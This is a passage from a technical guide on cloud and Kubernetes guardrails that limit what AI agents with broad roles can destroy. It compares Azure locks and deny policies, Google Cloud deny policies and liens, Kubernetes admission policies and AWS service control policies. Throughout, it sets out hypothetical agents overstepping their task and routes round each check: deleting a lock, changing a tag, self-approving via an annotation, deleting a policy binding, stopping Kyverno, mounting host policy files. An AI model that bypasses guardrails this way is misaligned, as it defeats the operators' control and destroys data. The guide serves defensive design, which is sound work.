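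A rule that depends on a tag also fails if the tag is wrong. The policy above blocks deletion but not changes, so an agent with the Owner role could change `prod` to `test` and then delete the account. A rule that matches only the resource type avoids this problem, but it also blocks the deletion of test databases.

### Deny assignments

Azure's role system includes deny assignments, which block listed actions for listed principals whatever their roles. Azure Resource Manager checks deny assignments before roles. Customers cannot create them directly, according to Microsoft's *List Azure deny assignments*. Azure creates them to protect certain resources, and a customer can get one by choosing deny settings for a deployment stack, a group of resources that Azure manages as a unit.

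Karpuragaurai (2026), in *System-protected tenant root deny assignment “[UnusualActivity] Full Deny” blocking Trusted Signing*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a deny assignment that blocked a user from performing any action despite their Owner and Contributor roles. The user reported that Azure had applied it at the top of the hierarchy after detecting "unusual activity", and that they could not remove it.

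Microsoft's documentation says a deny assignment can list data plane actions as well as control plane ones. However, an answer in another forum thread, Microsoft's *Deny Assignment Not Blocking Access to Storage Account*, says deny assignments do not block data plane actions at all. The documentation is the better authority on what the format permits, but the thread is a good reason to test a deny assignment before relying on it to protect data.

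### A request to delete a resource group

Suppose an agent has the Owner role on a subscription and concludes that a resource group called `orders-old` is no longer in use. The group contains a virtual machine, a web application and a Cosmos DB account that still holds customers' orders. The agent sends one control plane request to delete the group. The Owner role permits the deletion, and no deny assignment applies.

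In the first case, an administrator has placed a CanNotDelete lock only on the database account. Azure does not partially delete a resource group, so it blocks the whole operation, and the unlocked virtual machine and web application survive too.

The agent receives an error about the lock. It may stop and report the problem, but if it treats the lock as an obstacle to its task, it can send a request to delete the lock, which the Owner role also permits. If it then repeats its first request, Azure deletes the group and the orders in it.

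In the second case there is no lock, but the central team has assigned the denyAction policy above to a management group that contains the subscription, and the database account has the `prod` tag. When Azure receives the request to delete the resource group, it checks the resources inside against the policy, finds that the account matches, and returns error 403 (Forbidden). The resource group remains intact.

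The agent cannot remove this obstacle in the same way, because its Owner role stops at the subscription and the policy is assigned one level up. If the agent tries to delete only the database account, it gets the same error. It could still change the tag, empty the database through the data plane, or delete the virtual machine and the web application one at a time, since the policy does not cover them. If `cascadeBehaviors` had been set to `allow` in the policy, the first request would have deleted everything.

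### Google Cloud's organization, deny and boundary policies

Google Cloud has a similar hierarchy, in which an organization contains folders, folders contain projects, and projects contain resources. Google Cloud describes organization policies as constraints that administrators configure centrally across this hierarchy. Some restrict which services the organization can use or where resources may be located. Administrators can also use a custom constraint to limit which roles anyone may grant, which could stop an agent from creating a new identity and making it an Owner.

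Most of these constraints limit how people may set up resources. To block specific actions by specific principals, an administrator writes an IAM deny policy and attaches it to the organization, a folder or a project. Google Cloud's *Deny policies* says that each rule lists the principals, the permissions they may not use, and any exceptions. The rule applies whatever roles the principals have, and everything below the attachment point inherits it. A more permissive deny policy on a project cannot override a stricter one on the organization.

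In an example from Google, an organization tags its projects as development, test or production. A deny rule stops everyone except members of a group called project-admins from deleting projects tagged as production. Bola and Kiran both have a role that lets them delete projects, but only Kiran is in the group. Bola can therefore delete only development and test projects. Kiran can also delete production projects, and so can an agent that uses Kiran's identity.

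A deny rule's condition can test only resource tags. If Google Cloud cannot evaluate the condition, it applies the rule and refuses the request. For some services, an administrator can deny a group of permissions with a wildcard, which also covers matching permissions that Google adds later. But customers can deny only the permissions on a list that Google publishes, so a central team should check the list before assuming that it can block a destructive operation.

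An administrator binds a principal access boundary policy to a set of principals, and the policy lists the organizations, folders or projects that those principals are eligible to access. It doesn't grant access by itself. Google Cloud's *Principal access boundary policies* includes agent identities, a type of principal for AI agents, among the sets an administrator can bind a policy to. A company could confine all of a project's agent identities to that project, even if someone later grants one of them a role elsewhere. An agent that uses a developer's own login would not be in that set.

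Two features make these boundaries easy to weaken by accident. First, the policies are additive. If one policy limits an agent to a single project and another policy for the same agent lists the whole organization, the agent is eligible to access all of it. On AWS, by contrast, each further level of service control policies can only narrow access. Second, a principal with no boundary policy is eligible to access everything, so removing an agent's last boundary policy lifts the limit.

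Boundary policies also have versions, and each version can block only certain permissions. In Google's example, a user called Lee has a boundary that excludes resources outside the company and a role that includes taking snapshots of data-processing jobs. If the policy's version cannot block that permission, Lee can still take snapshots of jobs in other organizations. New versions cover more permissions, but administrators have to update their policies to use them. Google advises against automatic updates because principals might unexpectedly lose access.

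### How Google Cloud reaches a decision

Google Cloud suggests thinking of the evaluation in three stages:

1. It checks the principal access boundary policies. If any apply and none of them includes the resource, it refuses the request.
2. It checks the deny policies on the resource and on every level above it. If one forbids a permission that the request needs, it refuses the request.
3. It checks the allow policies, which grant roles, on the same levels. If none of them grants the permission, it refuses the request.

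In practice Google Cloud evaluates all three types at once and then combines the results, but the outcome is the same because any one of them can cause a refusal:

effective permissions = (A ∩ E) − D

Here, A is the set of requests that the allow policies permit, E is the set that the boundary policies do not block, and D is the set that the deny policies forbid. If a principal has no boundary policy, E contains every request. As on AWS, a broader role cannot allow a request that is in D or outside E.

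### Project liens

A lien is Google Cloud's closest equivalent to an Azure lock. It blocks the deletion of a project until someone removes the lien. Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens* says that a lien can't restrict any other action. An agent could still delete every database and server in the project.

Liens also share the main weakness of locks, because a project's Owner role includes permission to remove them by default, as does the dedicated Project Lien Modifier role. Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* describes how to take this permission away from everyone. Administrators replace the Owner role with a narrower one and create a custom role that can only change liens. Anyone who needs to remove a lien requests the custom role for a limited time, such as an hour, and a second person has to approve the request. An agent may still be able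 to submit a request, but it cannot remove the lien until that person approves.

### The three clouds side by side

The table compares the mechanisms on all three platforms. An administrator can attach some policies at several levels, and lifting one requires authority at the level where it is attached, which may be above the agent's own role.

| Mechanism | Attaches to | Blocks | Who can lift it |
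|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service control policy | The root, an organizational unit or an account | Actions by principals in member accounts | An administrator in the management account |
| AWS resource control policy | The root, an organizational unit or an account | Actions on supported resources in member accounts, whoever requests them | An administrator in the management account |
| AWS permissions boundary | One user or role | Actions outside the boundary, apart from some direct grants by resource-based policies | An account administrator, unless a deny prevents it |
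| Azure resource lock | A subscription, resource group or resource | Deletion, or deletion and change, on the control plane | An Owner, a User Access Administrator or anyone else with the lock permission |
| Azure Policy, deny | A management group, subscription or resource group | Creating or updating resources with forbidden properties | Anyone who can remove the assignment at its own level |
| Azure Policy, denyAction | A management group, subscription or resource group | Deletion of matching resources | Anyone who can remove the assignment at its own level |
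| Azure deny assignment | Any level from management group to resource | Listed actions by listed principals | Azure; customers can influence it only through a deployment stack |
| Google organization policy | An organization, folder or project | Services, settings or role grants that the constraint forbids | Anyone who can edit organization policies at that level |
| Google IAM deny policy | An organization, folder or project | Listed permissions, for principals without an exception | Anyone who can edit deny policies at that level |
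| Google principal access boundary policy | A set of principals | Access to resources outside the listed ones, for supported permissions | Anyone who can edit the policy or its binding |
| Google project lien | A project | Deletion of the project | An Owner, a Project Lien Modifier or anyone else with the lien permission |

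## How do admission controllers limit an agent inside a Kubernetes cluster?

A Kubernetes cluster is a group of servers that run software in containers. People and programs manage it by sending requests to the cluster's API server, which is separate from the cloud provider's API. On AWS, a request to delete a whole cluster goes to the Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS), and a service control policy can deny it. A request to delete a database running inside the cluster goes to the cluster's API server. AWS does not check that request against its organization policies, so whether it succeeds depends on the cluster's own rules.

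Cloud providers can tie cluster logins to their own cloud identities, which lets an organization keep an agent out of a cluster. But an agent on a laptop typically inherits its user's access (Ableidinger, 2026, *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*). On a platform engineer's laptop, that access usually includes credentials for `kubectl`, the standard command-line tool for Kubernetes.

Some deletions inside a cluster lead to requests to the cloud. An application reserves storage through an object called a persistent volume claim, and when someone deletes the claim, the cluster's storage driver may send the cloud a request to delete the disk behind it. A service control policy could refuse that request, but the request comes from the driver's role, not the agent's, so the policy would also block the driver's routine clean-up.

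### Why cluster roles cannot refuse a request

Kubernetes has its own permission system, role-based access control (RBAC). An administrator writes a role that lists permitted actions on certain types of object, then binds it to a user, a group or a service account (an identity for a program). RBAC has no deny rules and, as on Azure, one role cannot limit another. The broadest standard role, cluster-admin, allows every action on every object.

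Kubernetes developers considered adding deny rules in 2026, but *KEP-5793*, a design proposal for protecting a cluster's policies, rejected the idea because it would require a major redesign of RBAC and have far-reaching effects on other components. An administrator therefore needs admission control to block a request that the caller's role allows.

### The path of a request

A request to change something in a cluster goes through five steps:

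1. **Authentication.** The API server establishes who the caller is.
2. **Authorization.** It checks whether the caller's roles allow the action.
3. **Mutating admission.** Rules at this step can change the object in the request, for instance by adding a default setting.
4. **Validating admission.** Rules at this step can accept or refuse the request. If several apply, one refusal is enough to stop it.
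5. **Storage.** The API server writes the change to etcd, the cluster's database, and programs called controllers then carry it out.

Zachary Cayou, a platform engineer, explains in SMS's *Preventing Destructive Automation in Kubernetes* that controllers act only on objects that have already passed admission. Admission is therefore the last chance to stop a bad change before it becomes part of the cluster's intended state. He adds that people, deployment pipelines and controllers all use the same path, so one rule covers them.

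Admission rules matter for teams that practise GitOps, meaning they keep a cluster's configuration in a Git repository and let a controller apply it. An agent that works on the repository may have no access to the cluster. If it removes a database from the configuration and someone merges the change, the controller may later send the deletion request under its own identity. Limits on the agent's cluster role don't affect that request, but an admission rule about the database still applies to it.

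### Requests that skip admission

Admission controllers apply to requests that create, update or delete objects, and to some connections, such as opening a shell in a container. They do not apply to reads. If an agent's role lets it read Secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys, no admission rule can stop the agent from copying them all, and preventing this requires a narrower role.

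An admission rule can block an agent from opening a shell in a container, but it cannot check the commands the agent runs once the shell is open. An agent with a shell in a database container can therefore empty the tables, just as an agent with the database password can on AWS or Azure.

Kubernetes also exempts a few types of request from its built-in policies, because a faulty rule that blocked them could lock everyone out of the cluster. These requests only check who a caller is or what that caller may do. From version 1.37, Kubernetes by default exempts them from webhooks too, which are checks that run in an outside service.

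### Built-in policies and webhook engines

Admission controllers are plugins inside the API server. The Kubernetes documentation describes startup flags that switch individual plugins on and off. Most plugins enforce a fixed rule, but some let administrators write their own rules.

One admission controller is ValidatingAdmissionPolicy. Its policies contain conditions written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), which the API server evaluates itself. A policy has no effect until an administrator creates a second object, a ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding, which determines where the policy applies and what happens when a request breaks it. The action Deny refuses the request, while Audit lets it through and records it in the audit log. An administrator can move from Audit to Deny by changing only the binding. One policy can have many bindings, so a team can enforce a rule in production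 while still observing its effects elsewhere.

The other option is a webhook, where the API server sends the details of a request to a separate service and waits for that service to allow or reject it. Kyverno and OPA Gatekeeper are widely used policy engines that work this way.

| | ValidatingAdmissionPolicy | Kyverno and Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check runs | In the API server | In a separate service, usually in the same cluster |
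| Language | CEL | Mainly YAML for Kyverno and Rego, a policy language, for Gatekeeper |
| Can change an object | No, but the related MutatingAdmissionPolicy can | Yes |
| Typical reason a check cannot run | An expression causes an error | The service is down, slow or unreachable |

Cayou prefers the built-in policies for blocking deletions because they need no network call and no extra service to maintain, though he concedes that they are less flexible. A company that already runs Kyverno for other rules has less reason to switch. Giant Swarm, which manages clusters for other companies, includes a Kyverno policy that blocks the deletion of any object with the label `giantswarm.io/prevent-deletion`. But the label works only on the object types the policy covers, so Giant Swarm's *Prevent accidental deletion of resources* tells users to check first that theirs is included. Any webhook will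 similarly miss deletions if its configuration lists only creation and updates, because the API server sends it only the operations listed.

### Keeping credentials away from agents

Admission controllers cannot block reads, so an agent that runs in a cluster but does not need to manage it is safer without cluster credentials. An admission policy can enforce this when someone creates the agent's container.

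Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running agents in isolation, publishes a *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)*. Under it, the API server rejects any sandbox that would receive a service account token, whether automatically or through a manually mounted volume. Without a token, the agent cannot log in to the API server. The policy also forbids use of the host's network, which blocks the agent's route to the cloud metadata server, where programs can obtain the host machine's cloud credentials. Other rules require an isolating layer called gVisor between the agent and the host's operating system, forbid privileged containers and set limits on processor time and memory.

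The project tests the policy against a real API server with one compliant sandbox and 17 that each break a rule, and all 18 cases give the expected result in the published run. The tests show that the API server enforces the rules as written, but not that an agent cannot escape from gVisor. The policy covers only sandbox objects, so if the agent or its user can create ordinary containers, those containers need a separate policy.

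A refusal does not always reach the person or agent that caused it. When someone requests a sandbox through a template, a controller tries to create the sandbox for them. If the API server refuses, it returns the error to the controller. The original request still succeeds, and the error appears only in the controller's logs.

### When a check cannot run

Policies and webhooks have a `failurePolicy` setting, which determines what the API server does if it cannot complete a check. If the setting is `Fail`, the server refuses the request, and if it is `Ignore`, the server skips the check and continues processing the request. The setting makes no difference when a check runs normally and the request breaks the rule.

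Setting a webhook engine's failure policy to Ignore creates an easy way around its rules. Kyverno's containers usually run in the cluster it protects, so an agent with cluster-admin may be able to shut them down. The API server would then accept the deletions that Kyverno used to block. This could also happen by accident, if an agent trying to save money stops a service whose purpose it doesn't understand.

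With Fail, shutting down Kyverno makes the API server refuse every request that Kyverno should have checked. Depending on which requests the webhook covers, this can stop all deployments and even block the requests needed to restart Kyverno. *KEP-5793* suggests using Ignore while introducing a new webhook, and temporarily while diagnosing a fault. Kubernetes counts the requests that Ignore lets through, so an operator can set an alert on that count. For a rule that protects data from permanent deletion, Fail is the better long-term choice, because people can recover from blocked deployments more easily than from lost data.

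### A policy that requires approval

The policy below, a much shorter version of the one in Cayou's framework, blocks the deletion of a protected storage claim unless someone has approved the deletion. It uses labels and annotations, which Kubernetes users can add to an object. Labels are for selecting objects, and annotations hold other information.

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
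kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: protect-claims
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["DELETE"]
      resources: ["persistentvolumeclaims"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      has(oldObject.metadata.annotations) &&
      'example.com/approved-by' in oldObject.metadata.annotations
    message: "This claim needs an approval annotation"
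---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: protect-claims-binding
spec:
  policyName: protect-claims
  validationActions: ["Deny"]
  matchResources:
    objectSelector:
      matchLabels:
        example.com/protected: "true"
```

In the expression, `oldObject` is the claim before the deletion. The expression is true if the claim has an `example.com/approved-by` annotation. The binding limits the rule to claims with the label `example.com/protected`.

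Suppose an agent with cluster-admin is clearing out unused storage and wrongly decides that a claim called `orders-data` is no longer needed. When it sends the deletion request, the API server confirms its identity, and RBAC allows the action. During validating admission, the API server finds that the claim has the label but no approval annotation, so it refuses the request, and the claim and its disk remain.

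The agent can see from the policy's message what is missing. Because the policy covers only deletions and adding an annotation is an update, the agent can add the annotation itself and repeat its first request, which now succeeds. Removing the label would also work.

### What Cayou's framework adds

Cayou's full policy also checks updates. Callers can enter only their own username as the approver, and only if their role allows them to delete the object, so there is a record of who approved the deletion. The policy can also list users, groups and service accounts that may delete without an approval annotation, and an emergency identity can do the same for urgent work.

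The rule doesn't require a second person, however. An agent with cluster-admin has permission to delete, so it can approve its own delete request under its own username. It then needs two requests instead of one, much like an agent with the Owner role that removes an Azure lock. Cayou's examples of what the framework should catch are a bad merge, a misconfigured rule for removing old objects and a change that nobody fully understood. In these situations a conventional controller repeats the refused request unchanged, but an agent might add the approval annotation.

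To make approval independent, an administrator could let only a named group of people set the annotation. This works if the agent has its own identity, but not if it uses the login of someone in the group or can impersonate other users, as cluster-admin allows.

The published examples also need changes before anyone relies on them to protect storage:

- The binding for storage claims covers only deletions, so the API server never applies the rules about who can approve. Anyone who can edit a claim can write any name in the annotation. Adding updates to the binding fixes this.
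- The policy sets `failurePolicy` to Ignore, so an error in an expression lets the deletion through.
- The policy reads its settings from separate parameter objects, and the bindings allow the request if they find none. An agent that can delete the parameter object can therefore switch off the protection.

Cayou acknowledges the last problem in general terms, advising administrators to choose the default for missing parameters carefully and to monitor for gaps. He also lists other limitations. Controllers keep retrying refused requests, which fills the logs, so he recommends starting in Audit mode. Because features vary between Kubernetes versions, teams should test the policy at each upgrade. Most importantly, the policies cannot fully protect themselves, so he recommends keeping the configuration in a protected repository and limiting who can change the bindings and parameters.

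### Finalizers as an alternative

A finalizer, a marker on an object that makes Kubernetes wait before completing a deletion, can also protect a storage claim. MinIO's *PVC Protection* describes storage software that can add a finalizer to each of its claims. If someone deletes the claim, or the namespace (a named section of the cluster) that contains it, the claim stays in the "Terminating" state until someone removes the finalizer.

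VSHN, a company that runs applications on Kubernetes for its customers, compared finalizers with a validating webhook after an incident and chose the webhook. VSHN's *ADR 0019*, which records the decision, says that a webhook blocks a deletion before it starts, so there is nothing to undo. But a webhook cannot delay a deletion to give people time to change their minds. VSHN's *Deletion Protection* adds that managing finalizers on objects that another controller already manages causes conflicts and bugs. Finalizers also offer little protection against an over-privileged agent, since an agent that can edit the claim can remove the finalizer.

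### Deleting the policy itself

An agent with cluster-admin can avoid the approval rule by deleting its binding. Admission control does not prevent this, because Kubernetes does not apply policies or webhooks created through its API to requests that change admission policies, bindings or webhook configurations. If it did, a faulty policy could block its own removal and leave no way to repair the cluster through the API. The Kubernetes project has announced a fix for what it calls a self-protection problem, in which a sufficiently privileged user can delete critical policies.

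Administrators can reduce the risk by giving the agent a role that excludes these objects. This is worth doing, but it makes the protection depend on the agent's role again.

Policy enforcement has two further gaps. When a new cluster starts, or an operator restores one from a backup, the API server can accept requests before anyone has created the policies. Kubernetes also stores the policies in etcd, so a fault in that database can prevent them from loading.

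### Policies on disk

Kubernetes 1.36 introduced manifest-based admission control in 2026 to close all three gaps. An operator puts policy files in a directory on the machine that runs the API server and sets the `staticManifestsDir` option to that directory. According to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, the API server loads these files before it is ready to serve requests and applies their policies before any created through the API. Nobody can view or change these policies through the API.

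Policies on disk can also cover requests that change other policies. Kubernetes gives an example that blocks any update or deletion of a policy, binding or webhook configuration with a certain label. The expression checks the label on the old version of the object, so an agent cannot remove the label and then delete the object. The example in the documentation covers six types of object and is a better model than the one in the announcement, which leaves out mutating policies and their bindings. Kubernetes can let policies on disk cover these requests, unlike other policies, because an operator can correct a faulty file without using the API.

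An administrator could also move the storage policy to disk. The short version above would need only new names, because the names of policies and bindings on disk must end in `.static.k8s.io`. Cayou's full version would need rewriting, because policies on disk cannot read parameters from the cluster. The API server must reach webhooks configured on disk at a fixed web address, not through the cluster's internal service names, because the internal network may not be available when the API server starts. An engine that runs inside the cluster, such as Kyverno, would therefore need a fixed address that the API server can reach.

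If one of the files is invalid at startup, the API server does not start. If an operator introduces an error later, the API server keeps using the last valid version and logs the problem. The operator may then believe that a new rule is in force when it isn't, unless someone monitors the logs or the metric for failed reloads.

Large clusters run several API servers. Each server reads its own configuration files, and Kubernetes does not synchronize these files between servers. If one server has an outdated file, it may accept a deletion that the others would reject, and an agent that keeps retrying could eventually reach that server. Kubernetes publishes a hash of each server's configuration so that operators can detect differences.

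*KEP-5793* says that nobody can bypass or modify these policies through the Kubernetes API. That is true of direct requests, but an agent with cluster-administrator access that can run containers on the control-plane machines may be able to edit the policy files indirectly, by starting a container that mounts the policy directory from its host. An operator can prevent this with another policy on disk that forbids such mounts. That policy should also cover `kube-system`, the namespace for the cluster's own components, which Kubernetes's example policy against privileged containers exempts.

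### Availability in later versions and on managed services

The feature was experimental and off by default in version 1.36. In August, Kubernetes (2026) promoted it to beta in version 1.37. *KEP-5793* specifies that the beta is on by default, but it has no effect until an operator supplies a directory of policies. Before declaring it stable, the developers want feedback from at least two production users and stable use in production over at least two releases. There is little evidence yet of how well it works in practice.

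A bigger obstacle for many companies is that the feature requires startup settings and files on the control-plane machines. On managed services such as EKS, the cloud provider runs those machines and customers cannot normally change either. Unless the provider offers a way to supply policies on disk, customers have to rely on policies created through the API, and on roles that stop agents from editing those policies.

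### One platform team's approach

The content-delivery and cloud company Akamai combines admission policies with other protections. *GitOps Gone Wild*, a talk by Semaan and McGalliard at the KubeCon Europe conference in 2026, describes a setting called `protected` on the object that represents a cluster. Corey McGalliard, an engineering manager at Akamai, later drew on the talk for *One flag, many guardrails* (2026), a post for CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes.

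When an engineer switches the setting on, the platform does several things:

- It uses Kyverno policies to block changes to critical objects and their deletion.
- It adds finalizers to the objects that make up the platform.
- It turns on the cloud provider's own deletion protection.
- It pauses Crossplane, a tool that manages cloud resources from within Kubernetes, for critical resources.
- It prevents anyone from deleting infrastructure, removing an application or moving the cluster to another region.

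An agent that disables Kyverno is still subject to the cloud provider's deletion protection, which does not depend on the cluster. McGalliard told the technology site TFiR that Kyverno enforces policy across all interactions with the cluster. However, Kyverno cannot enforce policy on reads, so Akamai relies on narrow roles to limit them. Its *cloud native architecture guide* compares giving an agent access to a cluster with giving access to an intern or a senior developer, each with an appropriate scope.

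The talk's slides do not report how often the setting has stopped a harmful change. According to the slides, many GitOps failures happen because the wrong change spreads everywhere. A single setting makes it easy to protect every cluster the same way, but an agent with permission to switch it off could remove several protections at once.

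## Which destructive operations can be denied by default, and how are exceptions made?

A guardrail blocks only the operations its author chose to block, so a central team must decide which operations are too dangerous to leave to each role. AWS has no ready-made category for destructive operations. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* sorts actions into five levels: List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management. The Write level includes creating a storage bucket, deleting one and saving a file in one, so a policy that denied all Write actions would block most of an agent's useful work as well as deletions.

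Action names also don't reliably show which operations are destructive. A deny on `s3:Delete*` would block removing a tag from a file but not `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration`, which can make S3 delete every file in a bucket a day later.

### Sorting operations by whether a team can undo them

A more useful test is whether the team could restore what was there before, and what it would need in order to do so.

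| Operation | AWS action | Can the team undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a server | `ec2:StopInstances` | Yes, by starting it again |
| Deleting or overwriting a file | `s3:DeleteObject`, `s3:PutObject` | Only if the bucket keeps old versions |
| Deleting a database | `rds:DeleteDBInstance` | Only from a backup, without any later changes |
| Replacing a resource | `cloudformation:UpdateStack` | Only if the old resource or a backup survives |
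| Scheduling an encryption key for deletion | `kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion` | Only during a waiting period |
| Shortening retention | `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration`, `logs:PutRetentionPolicy` | Only until AWS deletes the first data |
| Switching off logging | `cloudtrail:StopLogging` | The team can resume logging but cannot recover the missing records |
| Deleting backups or old versions | `rds:DeleteDBSnapshot`, `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` | No, unless another copy exists |

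Deletion by replacement is easy to overlook because the agent may never ask for a deletion. CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building resources from a template, updates some resources in place and replaces others. According to AWS, CloudFormation usually replaces a resource by creating the new one, redirecting references to it, and then deleting the old one. Renaming a database in the template is enough to cause this, so an agent tidying up names could delete a production database by editing one line. AWS warns that replacing certain resources can lose data if there is no proper backup.

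Deleting an encryption key can do even more damage. According to AWS, data encrypted under a deleted key is unrecoverable, except for a few special types of key. One request can therefore destroy the contents of many databases and buckets that still appear to exist. AWS's key service requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days before deletion, 30 by default. AWS notes that scheduling the deletion may not immediately affect data keys that the main key has encrypted. An application that already holds one of these data keys may keep working for a while, so administrators can't rely on an early failure to warn them.

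An agent can also cause delayed damage by setting a retention rule that expires files. S3 then deletes the files itself, so denying deletion by users and roles does not prevent the loss. The guardrail has to block the change to the rule.

Protecting backups, old versions and retention settings should come first. If they are safe, a team can recover from many other mistakes, so it can allow more everyday operations. The same classification works on Azure, where a team would enforce it with denyAction policies, and on Google Cloud, where it would use IAM deny policies.

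### Deny lists and allow lists

A deny list names forbidden actions and an allow list names permitted ones, so the two differ in coverage and upkeep:

| | Deny list | Allow list |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The named actions | Everything that the list leaves out |
| Upkeep | When the team learns of another dangerous action | Whenever someone needs another service or action |
| A new AWS service | Available immediately, including its deletions | Blocked until an administrator adds it |
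| Typical mistake | A destructive request succeeds | Legitimate work stops |

AWS's *Strategies for using SCPs* notes that deny statements need less upkeep, because administrators don't have to update them when AWS adds services, and that they usually take up less space. But when AWS launches a new database service, an agent with an administrator role can create and delete databases in it until someone writes a deny statement for it. For organizations that prefer an allow list, AWS suggests checking records of which services each account has recently used. Those records may omit a service needed only once a year or in an emergency.

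An allow list of whole services also allows the destructive operations in those services. For example, a list that contains `rds:*` permits deleting databases. To exclude deletions, the policy's author would have to list every permitted RDS action and update the list as the service changes. A practical compromise is to allow a limited set of services and deny the destructive actions within them.

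Like an allow list, a deny statement with NotAction blocks every action except the ones it lists. An overlapping allow in another SCP cannot override the deny. AWS recommends this form for that purpose, though the list still needs the same upkeep as an allow list.

### An SCP for production

The following SCP is a short deny list for the Production unit:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
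    {
      "Sid": "ProtectProductionData",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "rds:DeleteDB*",
        "dynamodb:DeleteTable",
        "dynamodb:DeleteBackup",
        "s3:DeleteBucket",
        "s3:DeleteObjectVersion",
        "s3:PutBucketVersioning",
        "s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration",
        "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ProtectAuditTrail",
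      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "cloudtrail:StopLogging",
        "cloudtrail:DeleteTrail",
        "config:StopConfigurationRecorder",
        "organizations:LeaveOrganization"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The lines have these effects:

- `Version` identifies the edition of AWS's policy language. All SCPs use this value.
- `Statement` begins the list of rules, of which there are two.
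- `Sid` gives each rule a name that engineers can search for.
- `Effect` makes each rule an explicit deny.
- `Action` begins the list of actions that each rule refuses.
- `rds:DeleteDB*` covers database servers, clusters, snapshots and automated backups. It also covers a few harmless items, such as unused groups of settings.
- The two `dynamodb` lines protect tables and their backups.
- `s3:DeleteBucket` protects the bucket itself, and `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` protects the stored versions of its files.
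- `s3:PutBucketVersioning` prevents anyone from suspending versioning, the feature that keeps old copies. It also prevents anyone from turning it on.
- `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration` blocks changes to the rules by which S3 deletes files automatically.
- `kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion` protects encryption keys.
- The two `cloudtrail` lines protect CloudTrail, AWS's record of who requested what.
- `config:StopConfigurationRecorder` protects the separate history of how resources were set up.
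- `organizations:LeaveOrganization` stops an administrator of the account from taking it out of the organization and away from its SCPs.
- `Resource` applies each rule to every resource in the accounts concerned.

FullAWSAccess has to stay attached beside this SCP, which contains no allow of its own.

Under this SCP, an agent can still delete or overwrite a file in a bucket. The team can restore the earlier version if versioning is on, but if the bucket never had versioning, the original file is lost. An agent can also use `rds:ModifyDBInstance` to reduce an RDS database's backup retention period to zero, which deletes its automated backups. Engineers use the same action to enlarge a database or schedule its maintenance, so a blanket deny would block that work too.

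An SCP must use the names of the permissions AWS checks. A sample in AWS's *Identity Guide* lists the S3 API operation `PutBucketLifecycle`, but the corresponding permission is `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration`. A deny on the wrong name can look correct but block nothing.

### What the size limits allow

The production SCP is about 490 characters long without spaces and line breaks, less than 5 percent of AWS's 10,240-character limit. AWS's web console removes this white space when saving an SCP, but white space counts toward the limit when a command-line tool or script submits the SCP.

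AWS allows ten SCPs at each level of an organization, not counting inherited ones, and does not raise this limit on request. FullAWSAccess normally takes one of the ten places, which leaves nine for the organization's own policies, with a combined maximum of 92,160 characters. An organization can have up to five levels of units between the root and an account. Including the root and the account, that makes seven levels, so as many as 70 SCPs can apply to a single account.

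These limits are a reason to put universal rules, such as a ban on leaving the organization, at the root and save the space lower down for rules about particular workloads. When space runs out, AWS's *Get more out of service control policies in a multi-account environment* suggests merging statements that have the same effect, resources and conditions. In its example, a full-access policy of 143 bytes and a deny policy of 260 bytes become one policy of 274 bytes. AWS also suggests using wildcards and removing statement identifiers, although without identifiers it is harder to find the rule behind a refusal.

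Few production deny lists need such measures under the current limits. A team can usually list dangerous actions by name and use a wildcard only where it also wants to cover future actions. Exceptions take more space because a condition applies to its whole statement, so each different exception needs its own statement.

RCPs have tighter limits. An administrator can attach up to five at each level, each with up to 5,120 characters, and the mandatory policy that allows everything counts as one of the five.

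### Exceptions by resource tag

Suppose a team regularly deletes temporary databases from production. A central administrator could put the RDS line into a separate statement with this condition:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringNotEquals": {
    "aws:ResourceTag/allow-delete": "true"
  }
}
```

The deny then applies to every database except those with the tag `allow-delete` set to `true`. A database without the tag stays protected, because AWS treats a missing value as not equal to `true`. The opposite design, which denies deletion only if a database has the tag `prod`, leaves a database unprotected whenever someone forgets the tag.

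A tag exception is secure only if the administrator restricts who may change the tag. Otherwise, an agent with AdministratorAccess can use `rds:AddTagsToResource` to tag a database and then delete it, much as an agent in a Kubernetes cluster can add the approval annotation itself.

AWS's *Securing resource tags used for authorization using a service control policy* shows how long an SCP that protects tags can be. In its example, a company uses tags to determine which project may use which resource. The SCP denies a tag change if the caller has no project tag, if the caller's project tag differs from the resource's, or if the caller tries to set the project tag to another project's value. It covers EC2, IAM, RDS and EFS (a file storage service) in 2,859 characters, which is more than a quarter of the current limit for one SCP. Covering more services takes more text.

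An SCP that blocks tag removal on one service may not block it on another. In the forum thread *SCP to deny tag deletion not working for SQS*, a user reported that an SCP prevented people from removing tags on EC2 but not on SQS, Amazon's message queue service. According to the accepted answer, AWS does not evaluate SCPs in one central place. A team that relies on a tag therefore has to test the policy on every service where the tag matters.

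Even when project tags are locked correctly, someone can still set them. AWS's example exempts a role called `iam-admin`, so an agent that can assume this role can change any project tag.

If the exceptions are few and stable, an administrator can exempt individual resources from the deny by listing them under NotResource instead of using tags. AWS now does this in an example that previously exempted roles with a certain tag, and says the older version created a security risk if someone applied the tag incorrectly. Nobody in a member account can edit the list, but the central team has to update it for each new resource.

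### Exceptions by exempt role

An administrator can instead exempt a role from the deny, whatever resource it acts on. The condition for a role called ProdPipeline looks like this:

```json
"Condition": {
  "ArnNotLike": {
    "aws:PrincipalArn":
      "arn:aws:iam::*:role/ProdPipeline"
  }
}
```

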